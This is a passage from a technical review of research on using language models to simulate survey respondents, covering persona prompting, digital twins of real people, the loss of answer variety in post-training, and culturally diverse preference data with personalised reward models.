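Errors within the political parties were about 10 to 14 points, compared with 6.6 for the population as a whole. THESEUS pulled every party towards an even split, whereas Pew's twins and Chen and colleagues' personas exaggerated the differences between groups. Knowing that a simulated subgroup is inaccurate is therefore not enough to work out which way to correct it.

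The benchmark *SimBench* gives a model a description of a group, instead of personas for individuals, and asks it to predict the distribution of the group's answers. The score depends on how far the prediction is from the real distribution. A perfect match scores 100, and predicting that every option is equally popular scores 0. If 70% of people choose A over B and the model predicts 60%, it scores roughly 50, because its error is half that of an even split. Of the 45 models tested, all now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.8, and ten scored below 0. Extra reasoning before answering brought no real benefit.

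The leading models did best on ordinary opinion questions and worse at predicting choices, such as between two gambles. On tests of manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, they often did worse than if they had predicted an even split among the answers. The researchers attribute this to post-training, which discourages models from expressing such views. Simulated users who are never manipulative or paranoid would make an assistant's job look easier than it is.

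*SimBench* also measures how much worse a model does when it simulates a specific group instead of everyone who answered the same question. Scores fell most, by 9.9 points, for groups defined by how much people practise their religion. They fell by 5.0 points for political affiliation or ideology, 4.8 for religious affiliation, 4.5 for income or social standing, 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender. The researchers had picked questions on which groups differ most, so the drops are probably smaller on ordinary questions. That religious practice had the largest drop is still a problem for anyone simulating constraints, because whether a dinner guest will eat pork, for example, depends more on practice than on affiliation.

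### When the persona hardly matters

Some results seem to show the opposite of over-determination. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) reports that replacing the whole identity in a prompt with another improved Mistral-7B's predictions for the new group by less than 2% of the model's total error, and by 3.9% for an instruction-tuned version. On one question, people aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but switching the persona from one age group to the other moved the prediction by 1.7 points.

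Robbani also looked for the missing information inside the model. Mistral-7B has 1,024 attention heads, small components that pass information between the words of a text. In one of them, groups whose real opinions were similar also had similar internal representations. The correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.67, depending on the traits, and was weakest for combinations of race and religion. A simple statistical model based on this head predicted a group's answers 21% to 31% more accurately than Mistral-7B's own output did. Mistral-7B seems to have learned something about how groups differ but made little use of it when answering. Even the predictions based on this head, however, were less accurate than averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question, which uses no information about the group itself.

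The 2% is less striking than it sounds, for two reasons. First, Robbani compared the improvement with the model's total error rather than with the real difference between the groups. Real groups hardly differ on many questions, so even an accurate simulator would barely change its answers on those questions. Second, the measure records only movement towards the new group's real answers, so a model that changed its answers a great deal in the wrong direction would score no better than one that didn't change them at all.

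Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, asked how many traits a model uses at once. They took 15 surveys from Pew's American Trends Panel and had eight models predict how 1,000 people with one, two or three given traits would answer. Simulation is most appealing for combinations of traits, because one survey may include only about thirty Black Republicans.

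Rennard and Xypolopoulos used real people's answers to set their test's standard for how two traits should combine. Suppose 40% of the public agree with a statement, as do 50% of Black adults and 35% of Republicans. Adding the two differences to the public's figure predicts that 40 + 10 − 5 = 45% of Black Republicans agree. The researchers found that real groups follow this rule closely.

The models did not combine a persona's traits. Each trait distorts a model's answers in its own way, so a model that used both traits should make both sets of mistakes at once. Instead, in 75% to 82% of cases, the errors for a two-trait persona looked more like the errors for one of the traits than like their sum. Because of noise, this would happen about 40% of the time even if a model combined traits perfectly, and 84% of the time if it always ignored one. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 78.4%, about 87% of the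 way from perfect combination to always ignoring a trait. A third trait added almost nothing. Telling the models to take both identities into account didn't help, nor did simulating one person at a time.

The trait that survived was often the wrong one. Compared with what the real data justified, models kept gender 12.5 points too often, and race 9.5 and religion 5 points too seldom. Post-training didn't cause this, at least in the two open models where Rennard and Xypolopoulos could check, because the bias was already there in the pretrained versions. For a persona like the warehouse worker, with a small budget, a religion and a recent arrival in the country, the finding suggests that a model may act on one of these and forget the rest. (The study covers only American opinion questions, though, and none about budgets.)

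GPT-5.5's errors were more than a third smaller than GPT-4o-mini's, but it was no better at combining traits. Combining them better wouldn't have helped much. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos added up GPT-4o-mini's predictions for single traits, the result was slightly less accurate than its direct prediction for the pair. When they added up the real survey figures for single traits instead, only about 6% of respondents would have had to change their answers to match the real group, compared with 24% for the model's predictions. A developer who has real figures for each trait can therefore estimate the combination by simple addition, without the model.

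### How the results fit together

A model can use one trait at a time and still exaggerate its effect. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that GPT-4o-mini nearly doubled the real effects of party and gender but got the size of race's effect about right. Chen and colleagues' most dramatic figures also concern politics. A study's findings therefore depend a good deal on the question and the trait, and no single correction, such as telling a model to pay less attention to identity, would suit every trait.

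The choice of model also matters. Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023, and Robbani took its answers from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of Chen and colleagues' four models, also showed the least over-determination with the single-answer prompt. Larger models may react more strongly to a persona without being more accurate.

Differences in prompts probably explain why studies disagree about variety within simulated groups. Most studies find too little variety, but Rennard and Xypolopoulos, who asked for the answers of 1,000 people at once, found too much. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested the effect of the prompt directly by giving GPT-4o the same 2,130 respondent-question pairs in two ways. The answers varied too little when the model was asked for one answer (a spread ratio of 0.61), and too much when it was asked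 for a distribution from which a program then drew an answer at random (1.34).

### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning a model on real survey answers makes its guesses more accurate, but whether it makes the simulated population more realistic depends on the measure. Suppose 100 real people split evenly across a question's four options, numbered 1 to 4, while a model puts 50 simulated people on option 2 and 50 on option 3. Both averages are 2.5, so comparing averages shows no difference. But the standard deviation is 1.12 for the real people and 0.50 for the simulated ones, which gives a spread ratio of 0.45.

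The Wasserstein distance counts how far answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here 25 people have to move from 2 to 1 and another 25 from 3 to 4, each by one step, which comes to 50 steps for 100 people, or 0.5. In general, with $F(k)$ and $G(k)$ for the shares of real and simulated people who chose option $k$ or a lower one,

$$W_1 = \sum_k |F(k) - G(k)|.$$

Unlike the spread ratio, this distance also grows when the simulated average is wrong.

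Ziaei applied both measures to 10,000 respondent-question pairs from the World Values Survey, covering 12 countries. Each persona was a paragraph of about 60 words covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in other people and the two scores of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Ziaei computed the spread ratio separately for each country and question, so exaggerated differences between countries couldn't hide a lack of variety within them.

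To find out where in training the variety is lost, Ziaei followed Llama 3.1 70B through Tulu 3, an openly published post-training recipe, and then trained the resulting model further on survey answers. The survey training paired each respondent's answer with somebody else's answer to the same question and made the respondent's answer more probable. It used 15 questions, and the test used six others. The Western countries in the table are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. The non-Western countries are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

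| Stage of training | Accuracy | Spread ratio, all countries | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After general preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After survey training | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Instruction tuning halved the spread while raising accuracy by less than one point, and it created a gap between Western countries and the rest. *SimBench* found the same pattern across 13 pairs of models, where instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree and lowered them on the questions that divide people most.

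Survey training raised accuracy by 8 points but narrowed the spread of answers again. The resulting model was the most accurate in the study at 57.9%. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%, and using each country's most common answer would have scored 63.2%. Simulated Nigerians differed from each other about a ninth as much as real ones did (a spread ratio of 0.11). The model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents when asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Most people everywhere do answer 1, but the average in Kenya was 3.44.

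However, even accurate predictions could produce a ratio of 0.50 or lower, because the model gave its single best guess for each persona and two people with the same persona often answer differently. Ziaei estimates that perfectly predicting each persona's average answer would give a spread ratio of only about 0.31. The ratios for Nigeria (0.11), Ethiopia (0.16) and Kenya (0.25) were below the equivalent estimates for those countries, so the model's answers there failed to reflect differences in the personas. The ratios for the Western countries were about twice their estimates. All the variety in these answers came from the personas, so the simulated Australians may have looked realistically varied only because the model gave too much weight to their descriptions.

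Training on a broader range of material may generalise better. Ziaei reports that *Finetuning LLMs for human behavior prediction in social science experiments* (Kolluri et al., 2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On unseen studies, the best model's predictions were 26% closer to the human distributions than its base model's. Predictions can get closer to human distributions even while losing spread. In Ziaei's own study, survey training reduced the Wasserstein distance from 0.69 to 0.55 because the answers moved closer to the human ones overall, even though they bunched together. Kolluri and colleagues' data are American, so the 26% gain is weak evidence that such training would work for Nigeria.

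### Attempts to restore the spread

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy to try. Temperature 0 always picks the most probable answer, while temperature 1 draws answers in proportion to the model's probabilities. For the survey-trained Tulu model, going from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the answers. The spread ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51, and the Wasserstein distance barely changed. Training had probably left nearly all the probability on one answer, so drawing at random would return that answer almost every time. Ziaei didn't inspect the probabilities or try temperatures above 1.

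Ziaei also tried reinforcement learning on a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with a reward based on how popular an answer was among real people in the same country. This made the results much worse, lowering the spread ratio to 0.21. The reward caused the drop because the model gets the highest score by always giving the most popular answer. If 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, A earns 1 point and B earns 0.67. To preserve variety, a reward would have to score a whole set of answers at once.

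Prior mixing takes a small share of the answers from a different model. Ziaei sent a random 5% of the questions to the original Qwen 3.5 9B, which had no survey training, and the rest to the survey-trained Tulu model. On data not used to choose the 5%, the spread ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the Wasserstein distance fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51, while accuracy dropped by about a point. Nigeria's ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36, still well short of 1. Much of the added variety was probably error, since the original Qwen model was right only 39% of the time. Almost any source of scattered answers would raise the spread ratio, so it should be used with a measure like the Wasserstein distance.

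Asking for a distribution worked better on some questions, at least for GPT-4o. The spread ratio rose from 0.00 to 1.02 on the question about wife-beating, but it overshot to 2.02 on the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees. Overall accuracy fell by 12 points. Some of that fall is unavoidable, for the same reason that the random simulator of restaurant choices was right about fewer individuals than the one that always answered A.

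### Personas built from values

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, changed the persona instead of the model. They based personas on people's values, because age, education and country are only indirect clues to those values. To simulate Moldova, they drew Moldovan respondents from the World Values Survey, turned each one's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into short descriptions, and had a model answer other questions as that person. They averaged the model's probabilities over the personas.

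They tested this on the United Kingdom and nine countries at the edges of the map, including Ghana, Japan, Jordan and Sweden, with models from five families. For most combinations of model and country, value descriptions produced predicted averages closer to the real ones than a country label or demographic traits did. The improvement was largest for countries that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana. Adding the person's nationality helped demographic personas a lot but value descriptions only modestly, which suggests that country was serving as a poor proxy for values.

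The simulated answers still varied too little, so Abels and colleagues added a calibration step. Raising the temperature changes the average as well as the spread. Suppose a model's probabilities for the answers 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9, which gives an average of 2.57. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each, so the ratio becomes 1 : 2 : 3 and the average slips to 2.33, towards the middle of the scale. To prevent this, they multiply by a second factor. If $p_k$ is the original probability of option $k$ and $r_k$ its position on the scale, the new probability is

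$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T} \exp(\beta r_k),$$

where $T$ is the temperature and a program chooses $\beta$ so that the average stays where it was. They set $T$ for each question from the real answers to all the others. The calibrated answers varied about as much as human ones, with no change in the predicted averages.

This works better than prior mixing, but a developer needs real people's answers to use it. Value profiles invented by a model are no substitute: when Greco and colleagues had a model write a persona for each of 93,312 combinations of ten cultural variables, the model placed most of them in North America and Europe. The method therefore suits new questions about a population that somebody has already surveyed. Some of the gain may come from overlap between the personas and the questions. A persona that describes how religious somebody is gives strong hints about other questions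 on religion, but it may help less with a question about deposits and tips.

Abels and colleagues also claim accuracy only for populations. Calibration spreads out the probabilities until the group as a whole looks right, but it adds no information about any individual member.

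## Comparing simulated individuals with the people they copy

A digital twin works from what one person has said, so in principle it needs the stereotype of that person's group less. If the warehouse worker has told an interviewer that they send half their wages home every month, the simulator has better evidence about the restaurant deposit than "recent immigrant, aged 30". Two large American studies tested whether models use such evidence by comparing twins with the people they copy. One reported that its twins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves, while the other described its twins as "funhouse mirrors" that distort the people they copy.

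### A two-hour interview in the prompt

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 adults in the United States. An automated voice interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, following an existing life-history interview script and adding its own follow-up questions. It asked about their childhood, family, work, health, politics and debts, and how they would cope with a $400 emergency. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

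The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a 44-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. They also played five economic games for real money, including one in which they decided how much of $5 to share with a stranger. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To make a twin, the researchers put a person's interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. Other versions of the prompt contained five demographic traits (age, sex, race, ideology and party), a paragraph the person had written about themselves, the person's answers to other survey questions, or both the interview and those answers. The researchers always left out the answer they wanted to predict, and they dropped 27 survey questions that the interviewer had asked in nearly the same words.

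The first version of the paper used GPT-4o. The latest, from November 2026, repeats the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. Park and two co-authors founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

### What the 85% means

The 85% comes from the first version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and it doesn't mean that the twins got 85% of the answers right. People often change their answers when asked again, so Park and colleagues divided the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

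$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of answers the twin predicts correctly}}{\text{share of answers the person repeats two weeks later}}.$$

Suppose someone answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. If their simulated twin matches 68 of the original answers, its normalised accuracy is 68/80 = 0.85, even though it gets 32 answers wrong.

Normalised accuracy allows for answers that nobody could predict, but it is easy to misread. Predicting the sample's most common answer to each question for every participant is right 59.3% of the time. Because participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers, this method has a normalised accuracy of about 0.75 (59.3/79.5) without using any information about individuals. The score can also exceed 1. If a person favours one answer to each of a set of yes-or-no questions but gives it only 80% of the time, two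 rounds of their answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A twin that always picks the favoured answer will be right 80% of the time, which gives a normalised accuracy of 1.18 (80/68).

The table below shows the latest results, all with Claude Opus 5.5. The last column gives the average error as a share of the possible range, so lower is better.

| Information in the prompt | Survey accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Correlation with personality profile | Error in economic games |
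|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five demographic traits | 60.4% | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

On the survey, demographic prompting was barely better than giving everybody the most common answer. Simulations based on the interview scored 69.4, halfway between that baseline (59.3) and the person's own consistency (79.5). Those based on both the interview and survey answers closed two-thirds of the gap.

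In the economic games, giving the model more information about the person didn't help. In one game, players could send money to a stranger, who received three times the amount and chose how much to return. Participants sent 68% of their money on average. The model sent 50% when given no information about the player and 52% when given both the interview and the survey answers. A twin may therefore describe someone's attitude to money correctly but still be wrong about what they will do with their money.

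### The person against the stereotype

Park and colleagues also tested whether a twin answers as the person or as the person's demographic group, by comparing its survey answers with the person's own and with those predicted from the person's demographics. Twins given both the two-hour interview and the person's survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the demographic prediction 69% of the time. Twins given only the interview agreed with the person 69% of the time and with the demographic prediction 72% of the time. When the participants themselves answered the survey a second time, they matched the demographic prediction 60% of the time, so both kinds of twin were closer to the stereotype than the people were.

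When the interview-based twins' answers differed from the demographic prediction, the twins matched the person in 59% of cases, while the demographic prediction was right in about a quarter.

Over-determination also decreased but did not disappear. The average correlation between political ideology and other attitudes was 0.26 among the real people, compared with 0.57 in the simulations based on demographics, 0.43 in those based on interviews, and 0.38 in those based on interviews and survey answers. The spread ratio rose from 0.70 with demographics to 0.84 with interviews and 0.87 with interviews and survey answers.

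Twins may not work equally well for everyone. The table gives the gap in survey accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups that the model predicted best and worst. The last column gives the same gap for people's own consistency.

| Groups compared by | Demographic traits only | Interview | Interview and survey answers | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
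| Education | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Race | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

Richer information reduced the gaps by education and income, but it reliably reduced the ideological gap only when the prompt included survey answers. The interview alone widened the racial gap. Predictions may still have improved for every racial group, because demographic prompting had been about equally poor for all of them. Differences by gender were below one point throughout.

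The model was least accurate for people who hadn't finished high school and for those with household incomes under $10,000. These people also changed their answers most over the two weeks, so part of the gap arises because their answers were harder to predict. The figure for education is also unreliable because only 2.3% of the sample, about 24 people, hadn't finished high school, against a recruitment target of 10.6%.

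### Twins on unfamiliar questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, reported less favorable results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions. More than half came from personality tests, and others covered reasoning, economic preferences and prices. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and sharing misinformation, and 1,784 took part. Their digital twins, built with GPT-4.1, answered the same new questions.

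This gave 164 outcomes to compare. To measure accuracy, Peng and colleagues divided the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

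| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the full twins and the demographic twins was too small to distinguish from chance. The full twins' answers correlated more strongly with real people's answers, but their correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variance in people's answers (0.197² ≈ 0.04). Even the answers generated without personal information correlated positively with real people's, because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model responded to the wording.

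Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. In Peng and colleagues' example, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one, but the full twins' answers put the two people in the right order. Twins like these could help an assistant guess which of eight dinner guests is most likely to object to a deposit, but not how large a deposit that guest would accept.

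A simulator can also have a small average error because it gives everyone a typical answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests models on personality questionnaires and finds that many produce scores close to those of people in general. It therefore warns against treating a low average error as evidence of individualised behaviour.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five distortions. One is insufficient individuation, which includes what Wang and colleagues call flattening. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The full twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to the real people's (0.252).

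The evidence for stereotyping is similar. The full twins' answers were even closer to the demographic twins' answers, at 0.132. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the same model produced both sets of answers, so they share its tendencies. The better evidence is that adding the 500 answers to the 14 demographic traits barely improved accuracy.

The third distortion is representation bias. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Park and colleagues' results on education and income suggest that unstable answers may explain some of this. The two studies disagree on politics, since moderates were among the people Park and colleagues' interview-based twins predicted worst. This disagreement may come from how accuracy was measured. A cautious answer near the middle of a scale is rarely far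 from a moderate's answer, so it scores well on distance, but it often isn't an exact match.

The twins showed two kinds of ideological bias. They trusted other people more than their human counterparts did and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and less bothered by targeted advertising. A developer who used such twins to test an assistant would probably underestimate how many users object to the assistant collecting their data.

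The last distortion, hyper-rationality, means that the twins showed more knowledge and reasoning than the people they copied. They tended to display perfect knowledge on questions with correct answers, even though their prompts included the person's results on cognitive tests. A twin of the warehouse worker might therefore give the local rule on tips correctly, when the worker needs help because they don't know it. The twins showed some human biases, but mainly in well-known experiments. They reproduced the tendency to stick with a default option in a classic experiment but not in a new one, which suggests that the model had memorized the published result.

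In Park and colleagues' economic games, the simulated twins made more self-interested, earnings-maximising choices than the people they copied. Richer prompts didn't reduce this excess, which was as large with interview and survey answers as with demographic traits.

### Why the studies leave such different impressions

Some of the contrast comes from the measures. The correlations in Park and colleagues' main results compare a person's whole profile with the twin's, so a twin can score well by matching what people in general do. If nearly everyone gives more in one game than in another, a simulator that produces the same typical answers for everybody will correlate highly with each person across the games without capturing any differences between them.

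In the economic games, which prompt did better depends on how the correlation is calculated. The demographic prompt had a higher correlation than the interview across games (0.56 against 0.48), but a lower one across people (0.04 against 0.11), which is how Peng and colleagues calculate it. People's own answers two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.44 across people.

But the different measures can't explain all of the difference between the studies' results. Across people, the interview-based twins had a correlation of about 0.57 on survey questions with ordered answers and 0.56 on personality traits. (The survey figure comes from a method that adjusts for coarse answer scales, which tends to raise the correlation.) Both are far above the 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found.

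The interview format doesn't account for the rest, at least on attitudes, because interviews and survey answers did equally well in Park and colleagues' comparison. Removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered survey accuracy by only 2.3 points. A newer model isn't enough either. Moving from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised accuracy for every prompt, but the interview's lead over demographic traits stayed at about 9 points. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and their best correlation was still 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at temperature 0.

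The most likely remaining explanation is how closely the questions resembled the information used to build the twin. Park and colleagues had a model check the transcripts of 200 participants. The interview stated the answer to about 10% of a person's survey questions, and it stated or implied the answer to 41%. For the economic games, it gave any basis for a guess in only 5.5% of cases, and adding the interview did not improve predictions on those games. Results from Twin-2K-500 also fit this explanation. Peng and colleagues report that twins from that dataset had a normalised accuracy of 88% in an earlier test on held-out parts of the original survey. The same kind of twin did poorly on new questions, although the earlier test had no demographic prompt for comparison.

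Peng and colleagues also tested how well the 500 answers could predict a person's response to a new question. They trained a conventional statistical model on those answers and up to 650 people's responses to the new question. The correlation between its predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29. Most of what made people differ on the new questions either wasn't in the earlier answers or wasn't predictable from them. The twins did about as well as the conventional model trained on 180 people's responses, which makes them useful when nobody has been asked the new question yet. But a developer who wants to know whether users will pay a deposit would probably learn more from a few questions about money than from hundreds about personality.

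### Twins of people outside the United States

Both samples are American, and all of Park and colleagues' interviews and surveys were in English. Researchers have begun to build twins of Europeans from panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly for years. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) tests twins of 500 members of a German panel on 183 held-out questions. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses data from 6,276 members of a Dutch panel to compare prompts containing 34 background facts with prompts that add a summary of the person's earlier answers. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares demographic and survey-based simulations of attitudes to retirement and money, and reports national results for Germany, France and Spain.

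These are all rich countries with good survey data. Where no panel exists, a developer has to interview people first. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of tests, while each answer from an interview-based twin cost about a third of a cent. A recent immigrant who spoke little English couldn't have taken part in their study.

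## Predicting which answers people in different countries prefer

A survey of someone's values may be a poor guide to what they want an assistant to say. A person who tells a pollster that God is very important in their life may still want a restaurant recommendation that doesn't mention God. Some researchers have therefore asked people in many countries to judge assistants' answers directly. Developers can use these judgements to train reward models, which predict which answers people will prefer.

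PRISM was the first large dataset to link such judgements to detailed profiles of the raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific in late 2023. Samples of about 300 people each in Britain and the United States roughly matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity. The rest came from 33 smaller national studies.

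Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from an AI. They then held about six conversations: two on anything they liked, two about their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, usually in 50 words or fewer, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations.

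The models' ranking changed with the raters' region. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7B rose seven places in Africa, LLaMA-7B fell seven in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. These shifts are weak evidence of cultural differences, because random samples of 100 participants also disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. Participants also chose their own topics, and the ranking depended on the topic. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than participants in any other region.

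Disagreement within a country was easier to establish. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of winning against three others. Random choice would give 25%, so some models were clearly better liked, but none was the first choice of a majority.

### The same requests in five countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave everybody the same pool of requests, which makes countries easier to compare. The polling company YouGov surveyed 3,000 adults in each of Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States, with samples that matched the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for a funny wedding toast, in a main language of their country. (Indian participants could choose Hindi or English.)

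Each request came with four short answers. One was the default answer of the language model Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers picked two others that expressed opposite values and a third that was balanced. For 70% of the requests, the values came from the Inglehart–Welzel map. For example, if somebody mentions a loss, a traditional answer might refer to the support of their faith and a secular one to the time it takes to heal. A participant scored 1 for choosing a secular answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional one, and the researchers averaged these scores. They scored survival and self-expression the same way.

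People's averages were distributed similarly in all five countries. Most were close to balanced, but many people leaned clearly one way or the other. The map separates countries in the World Values Survey, which asks about God and abortion, but it hardly separated them on requests for things like wedding toasts and travel tips. The translated surveys left out a few requests that made little sense in other countries, such as one about the SAT, an American college entrance test. Leaving them out may have made the countries look slightly more alike.

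The differences within countries are probably smaller than they look. Each participant saw about 14 requests based on the map, or around seven per dimension. Even if nobody cared about values and everyone picked at random among the three curated answers, their average scores would vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 (0.41/√7). The comparison between countries doesn't have this problem, because random errors largely cancel out across 3,000 people.

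### Answers too alike to reveal a preference

Zhang and colleagues also gave the requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner of the map. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The researchers calculate that the English answers matched the scores of only 41% of people. They counted a person as matched if he or she scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models.

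The other 59% didn't necessarily dislike the models' answers. If everybody had chosen at random, only about a quarter would have landed in that corner (half on one dimension times half on the other). The main analysis also leaves out every choice of Llama's default answer, and those choices are the best evidence that people were happy with what models normally write.

The lack of variety is a more serious problem when developers collect preferences. They usually generate several answers to a request, from one or more models, and ask people to choose. If every answer to a grieving person is secular, a religious rater can only pick the one they dislike least, and developers learn nothing about faith from that choice. When the researchers drew four answers independently from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that expressed survival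 values. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help.

Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. To do this, they ask a model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

The researchers returned to PRISM's prompts to test whether more varied answers help a model learn. GPT-4o picked the answer that best expressed a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to prefer traditional answers gave the more traditional answer in 56% of comparisons with the untrained model when the candidate answers were PRISM's originals, which came from 21 different models. It did so in 81% of comparisons when the candidates were varied answers from a single model. The varied sets did best in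 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model size. Because GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results, the experiment tests what a model can learn from a set of answers, not whether the varied answers include what people want.

Zhang and colleagues then used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. These were different people from those in the YouGov survey. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. In the first turn, annotators chose among three deliberately varied answers and one default answer. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts.

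### A score that depends on the person

An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score for every user. A personalised reward model gives it a score that depends on the person. If $r_u(A)$ is the score of answer A for user $u$, the probability that this user prefers A to B is

$$P_u(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_u(A) - r_u(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of −2 gives 12%.

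Suppose answer A books the manager's quiet restaurant, and answer B suggests two cheap places and explains tipping. For the manager, A scores 2 and B scores 0, so the manager prefers A with a probability of 88%. The scores are reversed for the warehouse worker, who prefers A with a probability of 12%.

Suppose that 80% of users are like the manager and 20% are like the worker, and that a developer trains a single model on all their choices. Users choose A in 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 73% of cases. The model fits these choices best by scoring A about 1 point higher than the other answer, which predicts a 73% chance of preferring A for everyone, including the workers. It would make the same prediction if every user mildly preferred A and chose it 73% of the time. An assistant trained to give the highest-scoring answer will then choose A every time, so a fifth of users will always get the answer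 they usually reject.

Training a separate reward model for each person would take far too much data. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, use a formula that shares most of the learning among users:

$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u).$$

Here $e(x, y)$ is a list of numbers representing the request $x$ and the answer $y$, and the columns of $V$ are a few qualities the model has learned to score. The weights $\bar{w}$ record how much people in general care about each quality, and $\delta_u$ records how user $u$'s weights differ from these. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero gives the single model again, so the change in accuracy measures how much personalisation contributes.

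The researchers first tried this on 60 synthetic users with built-in preferences that often conflicted. A single set of weights predicted 52% of choices correctly, barely better than guessing, while each user's own weights predicted 91%. But on real choices from PRISM and Community Alignment, the personal weights made no detectable difference. The Community Alignment test used 200 people who had judged in English, with a median of 225 pairs of answers each, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the whole reason. Compared with treating a person new to the model as average, learning from five of their pairs made predictions 1.2 points worse, and learning from 50 made them no better.

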